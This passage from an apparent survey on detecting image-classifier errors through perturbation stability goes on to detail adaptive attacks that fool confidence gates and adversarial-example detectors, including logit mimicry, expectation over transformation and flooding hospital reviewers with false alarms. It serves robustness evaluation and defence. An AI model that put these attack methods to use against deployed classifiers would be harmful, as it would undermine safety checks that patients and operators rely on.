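The last step holds because the sum of two non-negative numbers is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. With a margin of 2, a displacement of length 1.2 cannot flip the label, because $1.2\sqrt{2}$ is about 1.7. A displacement of length 1.5 could flip it, but only if it raises a competing class and lowers the predicted one. Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to build a statistical guarantee against flips.

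Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and the displacement. The margin is already in the clean output, so label stability can add information only through the displacement. Kalita and Singh turn this into a redundancy condition. Suppose that among images with the same clean logits, the displacements have the same distribution whether the prediction is right or wrong. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, S, D) = P(\text{correct} \mid z)$$

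and no score that uses $z$, $S$ and $D$ can have a higher AUROC than the best score that uses $z$ alone.

They tested an approximate version of the condition on the 84 runs with frozen convolutional networks and transformers. They sorted each run's images into ten groups by margin and checked whether correct predictions had smaller displacements within each group. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. The mild changes moved the logits of right and wrong predictions by about the same amount, so which labels flipped depended largely on the margin. However, the test used only groups with at least five errors, which leaves out many of the high-margin groups that a gate would accept.

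The condition compares the consistency score with the best use of the logits, and the MSP may not make the best use of them. One perturbation-based score beat the MSP on clean data. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for the MSP. Kalita and Singh attribute the gain to averaging, which they say gives a better estimate of the probabilities, whereas agreement between copies gives only a noisier view of them. But the redundancy argument applies to averages too, so either the MSP leaves some of the information in the logits unused, or mirroring and shifting affect right and wrong predictions differently.

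Averaging did not beat the MSP across the thirteen architectures, where both scored 0.865. It can also make predictions less accurate. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, replaced single predictions with averages over 50 altered copies and found lower accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and medical dataset, with drops of up to 31.6 percentage points. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so even small rotations and crops changed them considerably.

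### Noise, and why the gain did not transfer

The redundancy condition can fail when the input is corrupted. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Across all 19 kinds, the consistency score was slightly worse than the MSP (0.828 against 0.835). It beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but was about 0.04 worse on blurred images.

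Noise made the networks overconfident, with an average confidence 0.38 above their accuracy. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score that used only the blur reached an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Two noisy images can have the same logits even if the noise determined the label of only one, and blurring helps to tell them apart.

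To use this in practice, a system has to know how much weight to give stability. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine the stability measures with ordinary confidence and tested it on noisy images. The gain over confidence alone depended on the training data:

| Labelled images used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
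| Corruptions other than noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |

The likely reason is that stability should get a large weight under noise and a small one elsewhere, and the combination cannot learn this without noisy examples. When the combination was trained on other corruptions and tested on blur, its AUROC fell by 0.046. The consistency score alone needs no labels, but a user who always relied on it would do worse on clean and blurred images. Stronger changes did not help either. When all six changes were applied at five levels of strength, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.903 at the mildest level and 0.755 at the strongest.

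Moving a classifier to a new hospital is another natural shift. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. Their perturbation score was the agreement between a network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. The baseline was the output's distance from the decision threshold.

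For findings that the networks reported as present, the baseline detected errors better in five of the six combinations of network and hospital. Chapagai and colleagues also combined the two scores, using weights they fitted at the first hospital. For one network, this raised the AUROC at Stanford from 0.607 to 0.625 but lowered it in Hanoi from 0.685 to 0.669. For the other network, the AUROC also rose at Stanford and fell in Hanoi, but by smaller amounts.

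### Stable errors and an under-trained model

Kalita and Singh found many stable errors on retinal scans from OCTMNIST, a dataset with four classes. They measure the problem by subtracting the average consistency score from the accuracy. For a frozen ResNet-18, this gap was -0.30 on the retinal scans and -0.07 on photographs of scenery.

The uneven mix of classes in the training data explains part of the problem better than the use of features learned from everyday photographs does. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of -0.21. Drusen (deposits under the retina) made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

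Correcting the logits for the difference in class shares closed about 40% of the average gap and raised the proportion of drusen that the models recognised from 14% to 53%. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet it kept its label under 82% of the mild changes. A model trained on few examples of a class can misclassify it so consistently that small perturbations do not reveal the errors.

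No version of the consistency score detected another fault, an undertrained output layer. Kalita and Singh stopped training the layer after 50 steps, when it was right 79% of the time but its average confidence was only 26%. Its probabilities were nearly uniform and hardly changed under perturbation, so its average consistency score was 0.945, compared with 0.955 for the fully trained version. Comparing the layer's accuracy with its average confidence is enough to reveal the fault.

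### Studies with more favourable results

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the robust radius, the smallest L-infinity change to the input that alters the label. Finding it exactly is impractical for a large network, so the paper follows the sign of the loss gradient and searches for the step size at which the label changes. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the radius had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.898 for the MSP. It also lost less of its ability to rank errors among high-confidence predictions than the other scores.

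The radius may work where label stability fails because it measures sensitivity in a harmful direction chosen for each image. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) justify a similar score, the margin divided by its gradient, on the grounds that two inputs can have the same margin while one margin shrinks much faster as the input changes. Chamon and colleagues' credibility profile also depends on this difference in rate.

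The advantage did not extend to harder datasets. Yan and Weng also retrained networks to move wrong predictions closer to the decision boundary and right ones further away, which should favour the radius. Even with this retraining, the radius was no better than the MSP on CIFAR-100 and was worse on ImageNet (0.847 against 0.868).

Shifts in a network's internal representation can also seem to indicate errors. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) rotated chest X-rays and measured how far their representations moved. In the quarter of images whose representations moved most, diagnostic models missed more disease (recall was 0.2 to 0.3 lower), although their average confidence was highest. However, recall counts only patients who have the disease, and the models' AUROC for diagnosis was also highest in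 that quarter, which suggests that a different decision threshold might recover many of the missed cases. Shu and colleagues did not test whether their score detects errors better than the MSP.

Finding the useful information that the MSP lacks may not require perturbations. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measure how typical an image's internal features are for its predicted class, using a part of the features that has little effect on confidence. Combined with the MSP, this measure matched or improved error ranking, measured by AUROC, in 379 of 385 tests under shift. They chose every setting on ordinary data, so their combination needed no labelled examples of the shift, unlike the one trained for noise.

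### A test procedure

A user can run the whole test on labelled images from the place where the system will work:

1. **Compare with cheap baselines.** Compute the AUROC of the MSP, the logit margin and the entropy, along with that of the new score. Include the average confidence over as many altered copies as the new score uses, since this shows whether the extra runs have a better use.

2. **Hold the margin fixed.** Sort the images into groups with similar margins and compute the new score's AUROC within each group. Values near 0.5 mean that it adds little to the margin. Use enough images for the high-margin groups to contain errors, and check on held-out images whether adding the score to the baselines improves their ranking.

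3. **Draw the risk-coverage curve.** This plots the error rate among accepted predictions against coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026) added a measure of distance from the training data to the confidence score and found that the ranking got worse. The loss was largest at 50% to 80% coverage and had almost disappeared at 90%, so the comparison has to include the coverage at which the gate will operate.

4. **Measure the cost.** Count the runs and gradient computations, then time them on the actual hardware. On a retrained CIFAR-10 network, Yan and Weng processed 952 images per second with the MSP and 60 with their search for the robust radius. A linear approximation of the radius processed 825 per second and ranked errors almost as well as the full search.

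## Defining the attacker and building an attack on the score

A score can pass every test on ordinary images and still fail against someone who chooses the images. To measure this, an evaluator has to state what the attacker wants and can do, then attack the score as hard as those limits allow. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this statement a threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The paper argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another.

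### What the attacker wants

Suppose a gate accepts the prediction for an input $x$ when the score $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$. An attacker might have any of four goals:

| Goal | Starting input | Prediction after the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a misclassification | Correctly classified | Wrong | At or above $\tau$ |
| Raise trust in an existing error | Misclassified and rejected | Still wrong | At or above $\tau$ |
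| Lower trust in a correct prediction | Correctly classified and accepted | Still correct | Below $\tau$ |
| Flood the reviewers | Many accepted inputs | Any | Below $\tau$ |

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call attacks that lower a model's stated uncertainty overconfidence attacks and classify them as a threat to a system's integrity. They call attacks that raise it underconfidence attacks and classify them as a threat to availability, because users who constantly see high uncertainty will disregard the output or waste time checking it. Suppose a gate accepts 900 of a hospital's 1,000 daily scans and sends the other 100 to radiologists. An attacker who alters 300 of the accepted scans and succeeds with 80% of them raises the number of reviews from 100 to 340 without changing any diagnosis.

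Each goal needs its own test because the attacks start from different inputs and push the score in different directions. A gate that rarely accepts a manufactured error may still be easy to flood with false alarms.

### Access, budget and knowledge

The attacker considered here can alter an input before it reaches the model but cannot change the model or how the score is computed (a dishonest supplier could change both). If the attacker has no white-box access and can only send queries, it matters whether the system returns the score, the class probabilities or only the decision to accept or reject.

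The number of submissions also matters when the score or the model is random. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised classifier that misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the image until the classifier got it wrong. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%.

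The budget needs a norm and a size, and a fair attack stays within the limits that the score's designers state. Small norm-bounded changes are a poor model of many real attacks, but Carlini and colleagues argue that a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. A limit on computing time is harder to justify. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) does not count a defence that takes ten seconds to attack as more robust than one that takes a second. Scores that run an optimisation for each input will slow attacks down, but this alone does not protect them.

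Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it through queries. Noise drawn afresh for every input meets this standard, even if the attacker knows its distribution. A fixed threshold does not, because an attacker with a copy of the score can submit inputs with known scores, see which ones the gate accepts and halve the range each time. Ten such queries locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within about 0.001. An attacker without query access can aim for the scores of typical, confidently classified images, which a useful gate has to accept.

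### Why a score-blind attack is weak evidence

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested detectors of adversarial examples against three adversaries. A zero-knowledge adversary does not know the detector exists. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters. A score-blind attack is the zero-knowledge case. Carlini and Wagner included this case only to show that some detectors fail even against an adversary unaware of them, and in their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues ask later researchers not to cite the 2017 paper to justify testing only this case.

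A score-blind attack pushes the image towards a wrong label without controlling the score. Another method, or the same one with different settings, may leave the score on the other side of the threshold.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) measured how misleading this can be by re-testing nine defences that do extra computation for each input, most of them by optimising something. One, by Wu and colleagues, takes 20 gradient steps on the image to increase the sum of the network's losses over all classes. Like Chamon and colleagues' credibility profile, it uses every class's loss, but it pushes the output away from equal probabilities rather than towards them, as the profile does. The table gives the accuracy of three robust CIFAR-10 networks under attack, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

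| Network | No defence | Defence, attack ignores it | Defence, attacks with and without knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| B | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| C | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

In the score-blind test, the defence yields a gain of 3 to 9 percentage points. Against an attack that accounts for the defence, the gain disappears, and network A performs better without the defence.

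An attack described as adaptive can still be a poor test of a defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although almost all of these had already faced some adaptive attack. The designers had often reused an attack that worked on an older defence without changing it to suit the new one.

### Writing the score into the objective

To hide a misclassification, the attacker has to satisfy two conditions at once. Let $m(x) = \max_{j\ne y} z_j - z_y$ be the lead of the best wrong class over the true class $y$. The gate accepts an error when $m$ is positive and the score reaches $\tau$. An objective that captures both is

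$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \min\left\{\frac{m(x+\delta)}{a},\ \frac{s(x+\delta)-\tau}{b}\right\}$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ put the two terms on a similar scale. A positive value means that the attack has worked. The same formula serves for raising trust in an existing error, starting from a misclassified image. To lower trust in a correct prediction, one replaces $m$ with $-m$ and $s-\tau$ with $\tau-s$.

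Adding the two terms is simpler but less reliable, because a large lead for the wrong class can make up for a score that the gate would reject. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if better values mean a stronger attack. One way to check this is to ask whether a perfect optimiser's solution would fool the gate. For example, Kalita and Singh's consistency score averages label stability with one minus the average change in confidence. An attacker might minimise only the change in confidence, since that part is smooth. But if all six altered copies switch to other labels at exactly the original confidence, the change is zero and label stability is also zero. The score is then 0.5, so a gate with a threshold of 0.8 rejects the image even though the attacker's objective is at its minimum.

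### Random and non-differentiable steps

Many scores add random noise, so a gradient computed from one draw may point in a direction that is useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the randomness:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[s(x;r)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x s(x;r_i)$$

If the score is a statistic over several noisy runs, each $r_i$ has to represent a whole set of runs, because the variance of a single run is always zero, and so is its gradient.

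Athalye and colleagues used EOT against a defence that randomly rescales and pads each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials. But EOT still needs a suitable objective. Tramèr and colleagues describe a noise-based detector that stopped most attacks combining EOT with the usual PGD objective, but stopped none after they changed the objective.

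Averaging also helps with scores that are jagged but not random. One defence replaced part of a network with a discontinuous function to make its gradients useless. At each step of their attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 noisy copies of the image. This cut the accuracy of the defence's stronger version from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

Other scores contain steps with no usable gradient. In Kalita and Singh's score, label stability changes only when a label flips, and one of the copies goes through JPEG compression, which rounds numbers. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) computes the score exactly on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Here, an attacker could replace each label check with a sigmoid of the copy's logit margin and treat JPEG compression as if it left the image unchanged.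 Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was much less effective and sometimes did not work.

An approximation is worth using only where the exact gradient is missing or useless. One defence removes noise from an image over several rounds. Its original evaluation approximated the whole process and reported 69.7% accuracy under attack. Because every step was differentiable, Croce and colleagues could compute the exact gradient. They averaged it over 200 draws and reduced the accuracy to 33.7%.

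### Steps, restarts and attacks without gradients

Stopping an attack too early is a common way to overrate a defence. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a group of networks that had kept 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD. Their accuracy against 100 steps was zero. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing, and starting from at least ten random points.

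The evaluator also has to decide which image to keep. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image, even if an earlier one had succeeded. With a gate, a misclassified image counts only if it also passes the threshold, and the first one is often a poor choice. Ledda and colleagues observed that uncertainty rises as an image crosses the decision boundary and falls as the attack continues into the new class.

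A different default distorts the results of tests that build an attack on the plain network and transfer it to the defended one. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, returns the original image when it fails, so attacking a robust network yields mostly clean images. In one such test by Croce and colleagues, the network without the defence had 53.9% accuracy. With the defence, accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's images and 52.2% on images that kept their unsuccessful perturbations.

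Gradient-free attacks provide a check on all of this. Some estimate the gradient from the model's probabilities, while others use only its final label. Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy under attack for a defence that raises the network's confidence in its prediction, which flattens the gradients but rarely changes the label. Croce and colleagues ran a label-only attack on it with 10,000 queries per image and measured 66.6%, the same as for the undefended network. An attacker can use this kind of attack on a gate by treating "rejected" as one more label, although randomness in the score will hamper it.

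### When the score is the result of an optimisation

In Chamon and colleagues' method, the submitted input $x_0$ affects the credibility profile only through $x^\star$, the point that the optimisation reaches. The attacker therefore needs to know how $x^\star$ changes with $x_0$.

Unrolling treats the rounds of the algorithm as the layers of one long network and computes the gradient back through all of them. It doesn't assume that the algorithm has converged. But each round already contains a gradient, so unrolling requires second derivatives, and its memory use grows with the number of rounds. Athalye and colleagues warn that gradients can vanish or explode over such a long chain. Croce and colleagues avoided this for Wu and colleagues' defence by building the attack on a 5-step version and testing it on the full 20-step version. Shi and colleagues' defence adjusts an image until two altered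 copies of it give similar outputs. Croce and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradients at the intermediate images, and its accuracy fell from a reported 51% to 3.7%.

If the algorithm has converged, implicit differentiation can skip the rounds. Write $R(x) = \tfrac12\sum_k \ell_k(\phi(x))^2/w_k$ for half the weighted squared losses. At the solution the gradient of the whole objective is zero, so

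$$x^\star - x_0 + \nabla R(x^\star) = 0$$

Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $x^\star$. Differentiating the condition gives $(I+H)\,dx^\star = dx_0$. If the attacker wants to increase some quantity $A(x^\star)$, such as the gap between the two highest credences, its gradient with respect to the submitted input is

$$\nabla_{x_0} A = (I+H)^{-1}\,\nabla A(x^\star)$$

Software can solve this system using products of $H$ with vectors, without storing $H$. The formula requires $I+H$ to be invertible. At a minimum where $I+H$ is invertible, it is also positive definite, which justifies a form of BPDA that takes less computation. This form omits the inverse and moves $x_0$ along $\nabla A(x^\star)$. A small enough step in that direction still increases $A$.

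The same condition, rearranged as $x_0 = x^\star + \nabla R(x^\star)$, gives the input that leads to a chosen optimised point. An attacker can therefore search over optimised points with high credibility for one whose input lies within the budget. Athalye and colleagues use a similar change of variables to avoid differentiating through an optimisation loop. With a neural network, the attacker would still have to run the real algorithm on the calculated input, because the algorithm might settle at a different point.

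The logistic example shows the effect on a small scale. Its figures come from an illustrative calculation, not a published attack. The input is again the logit margin, and both weights are 1.

| Input | MSP | Optimised point | Top-class probability there | Credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.74 | (-0.30, -1.36) |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 0.83 | (-0.19, -1.76) |

At an input of 2, $H$ is about 0.93, so the optimised point should move by $1/1.93$, or 0.52, for each unit of input. That predicts 1.58 for an input of 3, close to the actual 1.57. $H$ is positive everywhere in this example, so raising the raw margin always raises the credibility. Suppose a gate requires an optimised margin of at least 1.5 and the prediction at 2 is wrong. The gate rejects the prediction, but an attacker who moves the input to 3 gets the error accepted, even without knowing that the score exists.

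The gate makes the attack harder because the attacker has to push the input to about 2.85 on the wrong side to get a new error accepted, while just past 0 would be enough to change the label. Whether that extra distance fits within a realistic perturbation budget depends on the network. In a real network, raising the margin may also make the network more sensitive to the input, which lowers the credibility. In that case, the attacker needs the gradient through the optimisation.

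Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences, but did not include the method of Chamon and colleagues. That method's accuracy of roughly 23% at the largest budget came from a score-blind test, so it is an upper limit on the method's accuracy under an adaptive attack of the same size. These tests don't show how much lower the true figure is.

### Signs of a failed evaluation

Accuracy that stays high at very large budgets means the attack is broken. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Similarly, an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace an image with one from another class that the gate accepts, so every attempt to hide a misclassification should succeed.

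Pintor and colleagues applied this test to six published robust models, using ten images for each. Unlimited attacks failed on at least two images for every model, and on all ten for a model that appeared to keep 90% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. That 90% is poor evidence of robustness, since the same attack could not find errors that certainly exist.

Several comparisons can reveal the same problem at ordinary budgets. The attack's success rate should rise with the budget, multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, and white-box attacks should beat gradient-free ones. Random sampling should not find errors that the gradient attack missed. In Shi and colleagues' own evaluation, a single-step attack was often stronger than PGD, a hint of the weakness that Croce and colleagues later exposed.

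With a gate, one should also check how many images fool the network but not the score. If there are many, the attack probably omits the score from its objective or has a poor gradient for it. An attack can also get stuck among rejected inputs, as Pintor and colleagues found with a detector that treats "attack" as an additional class. After they changed the objective and ran more steps, the detector's accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 3%.

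Evaluators should combine the results of different attacks image by image. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, with 10 in common, the attacker can break 70, and reporting only one attack would omit 30 of them. The comparison also shows whether the adaptive attack misses images that a score-blind one breaks, in which case the adaptive attack needs more work. An evaluation can pass all these checks and still miss a stronger attack, so Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release their code and trained models for others to attack.

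## Attacks that make misclassified inputs look stable

Standard adversarial attacks often change an image just enough to change its label, so a little noise or blurring can undo the misclassification, whereas an ordinary image usually keeps its label. Several detectors of adversarial examples rely on this difference, but an attacker who knows the detector can look for a misclassified image that is as stable as a clean one.

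### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) removes detail from an image and checks whether the prediction changes. One method rounds each pixel value to a few levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. The other, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which erases large changes to isolated pixels. The detector runs the network on the original and both squeezed versions, and flags the image if the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between any two of the three lists of softmax probabilities exceeds a threshold.

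He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, searched for images that the network would misclassify both with and without the median filter. They left the rounding out of the gradient but included it when they computed the score. The attack worked on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. The attacked images looked less suspicious than the originals, with an average L1 distance of 0.168 compared with 0.225. Making them look stable required larger changes, which averaged 0.60 in L2 distance, compared with 0.21 against the same kind of network without a detector.

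### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used logits instead of probabilities and asked which class gains when noise is present. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted class for an image $x$, and $j$ any other class. The log-odds $d_j(x) = z_j(x) - z_{\hat{y}}(x)$ are negative, because $\hat{y}$ has the largest logit. Adding noise $\eta$ while holding $\hat{y}$ fixed changes them by

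$$g_j(x,\eta) = d_j(x+\eta) - d_j(x)$$

Noise usually costs even a clean image some of its lead, and it does so more for classes that are easy to confuse. The test therefore standardises the change for each pair of classes, using the mean $\mu_{\hat{y},j}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\hat{y},j}$ of $g_j$ on clean training images, and averages over many draws of noise:

$$\bar{g}_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{g_j(x,\eta) - \mu_{\hat{y},j}}{\sigma_{\hat{y},j}}\right]$$

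It flags the image as manipulated if

$$\max_{j \ne \hat{y}}\big\{\bar{g}_j(x) - \tau_{\hat{y},j}\big\} \ge 0$$

where the thresholds $\tau_{\hat{y},j}$ keep false alarms at about 1%. The class with the largest excess over its threshold is the test's guess at the true label.

Suppose a network labels a manipulated photograph of a dog "cat". The logit for "cat" leads the logit for "dog" by 20, but adding noise reduces this lead to 12 on average, a fall of 8. On clean cat images the lead falls by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the standardised change is $(8-1)/1 = 7$. This exceeds a threshold of 2, so the test flags the photograph and proposes "dog".

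The true class should gain most because the manipulated image is very close to the original. For PGD on CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. Adding noise raised the true class's probability faster than that of any other class the model had rejected, but on average it never became the highest. A score that only counts label changes would miss much of this increase.

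The test flagged 99.1% of PGD images and 0.2% of clean ones for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, at 2/255, it flagged at least 99.6% of attacked images for each of five networks. Roth and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the same statistics to correct labels, which raised the wide ResNet's accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 92.7%.

They then attacked the test themselves, averaging the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step so that the wrong label would persist when noise was added. The test still detected 71.4% of the attacks on the wide ResNet, with 4.5% false alarms. They concluded that an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it.

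### Fragility and excess confidence

Tramèr and colleagues explained why this attack had failed by splitting the average change into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[g_j(x,\eta)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_j(x+\eta) - z_{\hat{y}}(x+\eta)\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_{\hat{y}}(x) - z_j(x)}_{s_2}$$

The term $s_1$ measures fragility and is large when noise shifts the output towards class $j$. The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead without noise, so it is large when the network is very confident. To pass the test, an attacker has to keep $s_1 + s_2$ small.

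PGD maximises the network's error, so it produces abnormally confident predictions and a large $s_2$. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stops just past the decision boundary. This keeps $s_2$ small, but the image is so close to the boundary that noise easily reverses the label, which makes $s_1$ large. Averaging PGD over noise lowers $s_1$, but the predictions remain abnormally confident, so $s_2$ stays large.

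The table continues the example with invented numbers. The test flags an image if the lead of "cat" over "dog" falls by 3 or more.

| Image labelled "cat" | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Fall in lead | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 5 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Dog after PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 | Yes |
| Dog after the smallest successful change | 0.5 | -3 | 3.5 | Yes |
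| Dog after PGD averaged over noise | 25 | 21 | 4 | Yes |
| Dog made to match the clean cat | 5 | 4 | 1 | No |

The dog in the fourth row keeps a far larger lead under noise than the clean cat does. The test still flags it, because its lead started larger and fell further. An attack that aims only for stability will therefore keep failing, however many noisy copies it averages over.

### Matching the logits of a clean image

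The last row of the table describes the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the attacked image $x'$ would have the logits of an ordinary member of the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this fooled the classifier every time. The log-odds test caught 17% of the attacks when it used one source of noise. A more expensive version with ten sources caught only 10%, because it needs looser thresholds to keep false alarms at the same rate. Both figures come from an attack that ignored the noise. When Tramèr and colleagues applied expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over the noise, to this objective, detection fell to 0%.

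Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a similar attack. For each class, they averaged the logits of the clean images the network assigned to that class, once without noise and once with noise. Their "logit mimicry" attack moves an image's logits towards the first average and its noisy logits towards the second. They tested it on a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10, again at 8/255, and every attack fooled the network more than 99% of the time. They also built their own detector, a small neural network that takes the logits with and without noise as input. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate for one of the four noise levels they tried.

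| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 99.9% | 100% |
| Averages the usual loss over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Neither detector flagged more than 2.2% of the mimicry attacks at any of the four noise levels. Both flagged clean images more than twice as often, so a flagged image was more likely to be clean than an unflagged one.

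Hosseini and colleagues then retrained their detector on mimicry images, and it caught 62.7% of them. One possible reason is that the attack targets class averages, which makes the images it produces more uniform than real ones. But when the attacker added the detector's own loss to the objective, detection fell to 1.7%. They also attacked and retrained the detector in turn for 25 rounds. The final version caught 83.1% of the original mimicry attacks but only 2.9% of attacks that targeted it.

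They conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. A test on one network and one dataset cannot establish a claim that broad, but there is a general argument for it. If an attacked image had exactly the same logits as a clean image that the gate accepts, both without noise and under every draw of noise, then every score computed from those logits would be the same for both images. This includes the MSP and the logit margin, so adding them to the gate would not help. In practice, the logits match only approximately, and a defender can learn to recognise the remaining differences. The retraining results show how easily the attacker can then remove them.

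Matching may be harder on a network trained to resist attacks, because small changes to the input have less effect on its logits. Tramèr and colleagues expect their attack to be ineffective on such a network, and leave open whether a different attack would defeat the test.

### Stable under noise but close to the boundary

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to base a defense on the attacker's need for stability. They observed that random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, yet a gradient-based attack can change it within a few steps. After a conventional attack, noise easily changes the image's label. An attacker can fix this by pushing the image deep into the wrong class, but that makes it harder to attack again than a clean image.

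Their detector checks both properties. It adds Gaussian noise and measures the L1 change in the softmax probabilities. It also counts the steps PGD needs to change the label to a chosen class, and the steps PGD needs to change it to any other class. It rejects an image if any of the three numbers is too large.

To test the detector, Yu and colleagues gave their attack a loss with four terms. One rewards the wrong label and another rewards stability under noise. The remaining two reward images whose label would change after a single gradient step. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 (large enough to be visible in many images) and 20% false alarms, the result depended on the attack's learning rate:

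| Learning rate | Caught by the noise check | Caught by the step count to a chosen class | Caught by the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Each attack setting that got past one check did badly against the other, which Yu and colleagues described as a fundamental trade-off for the attacker. The worst-case detection rate of 49% looked like progress because feature squeezing caught less than 1% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

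However, an input can be stable under random noise and still be easy to change with PGD, as clean images are. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance of 0.5 from a 224 by 224 colour image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total length of about 39, but almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary. The part that points towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the noise crosses it about three times in ten million. PGD moves the image directly towards the boundary, so it needs to cover a distance of only 0.5. The same calculation applies to misclassified inputs, because it doesn't depend on which side of the boundary has the correct label.

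Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could handle the four-term loss, and they found a flaw in the code. Standard L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step has a fixed size. The code used the raw gradient instead, which can be as small as 0.00001 where the network is confident and close to 1 where it is uncertain. This flaw affected both the attack and the detector's step count, so the count depended on confidence as well as distance.

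Their own attack dropped the combined loss. It runs 100 ordinary PGD steps to get a confidently misclassified image $x'$, then searches the line between $x'$ and the original $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

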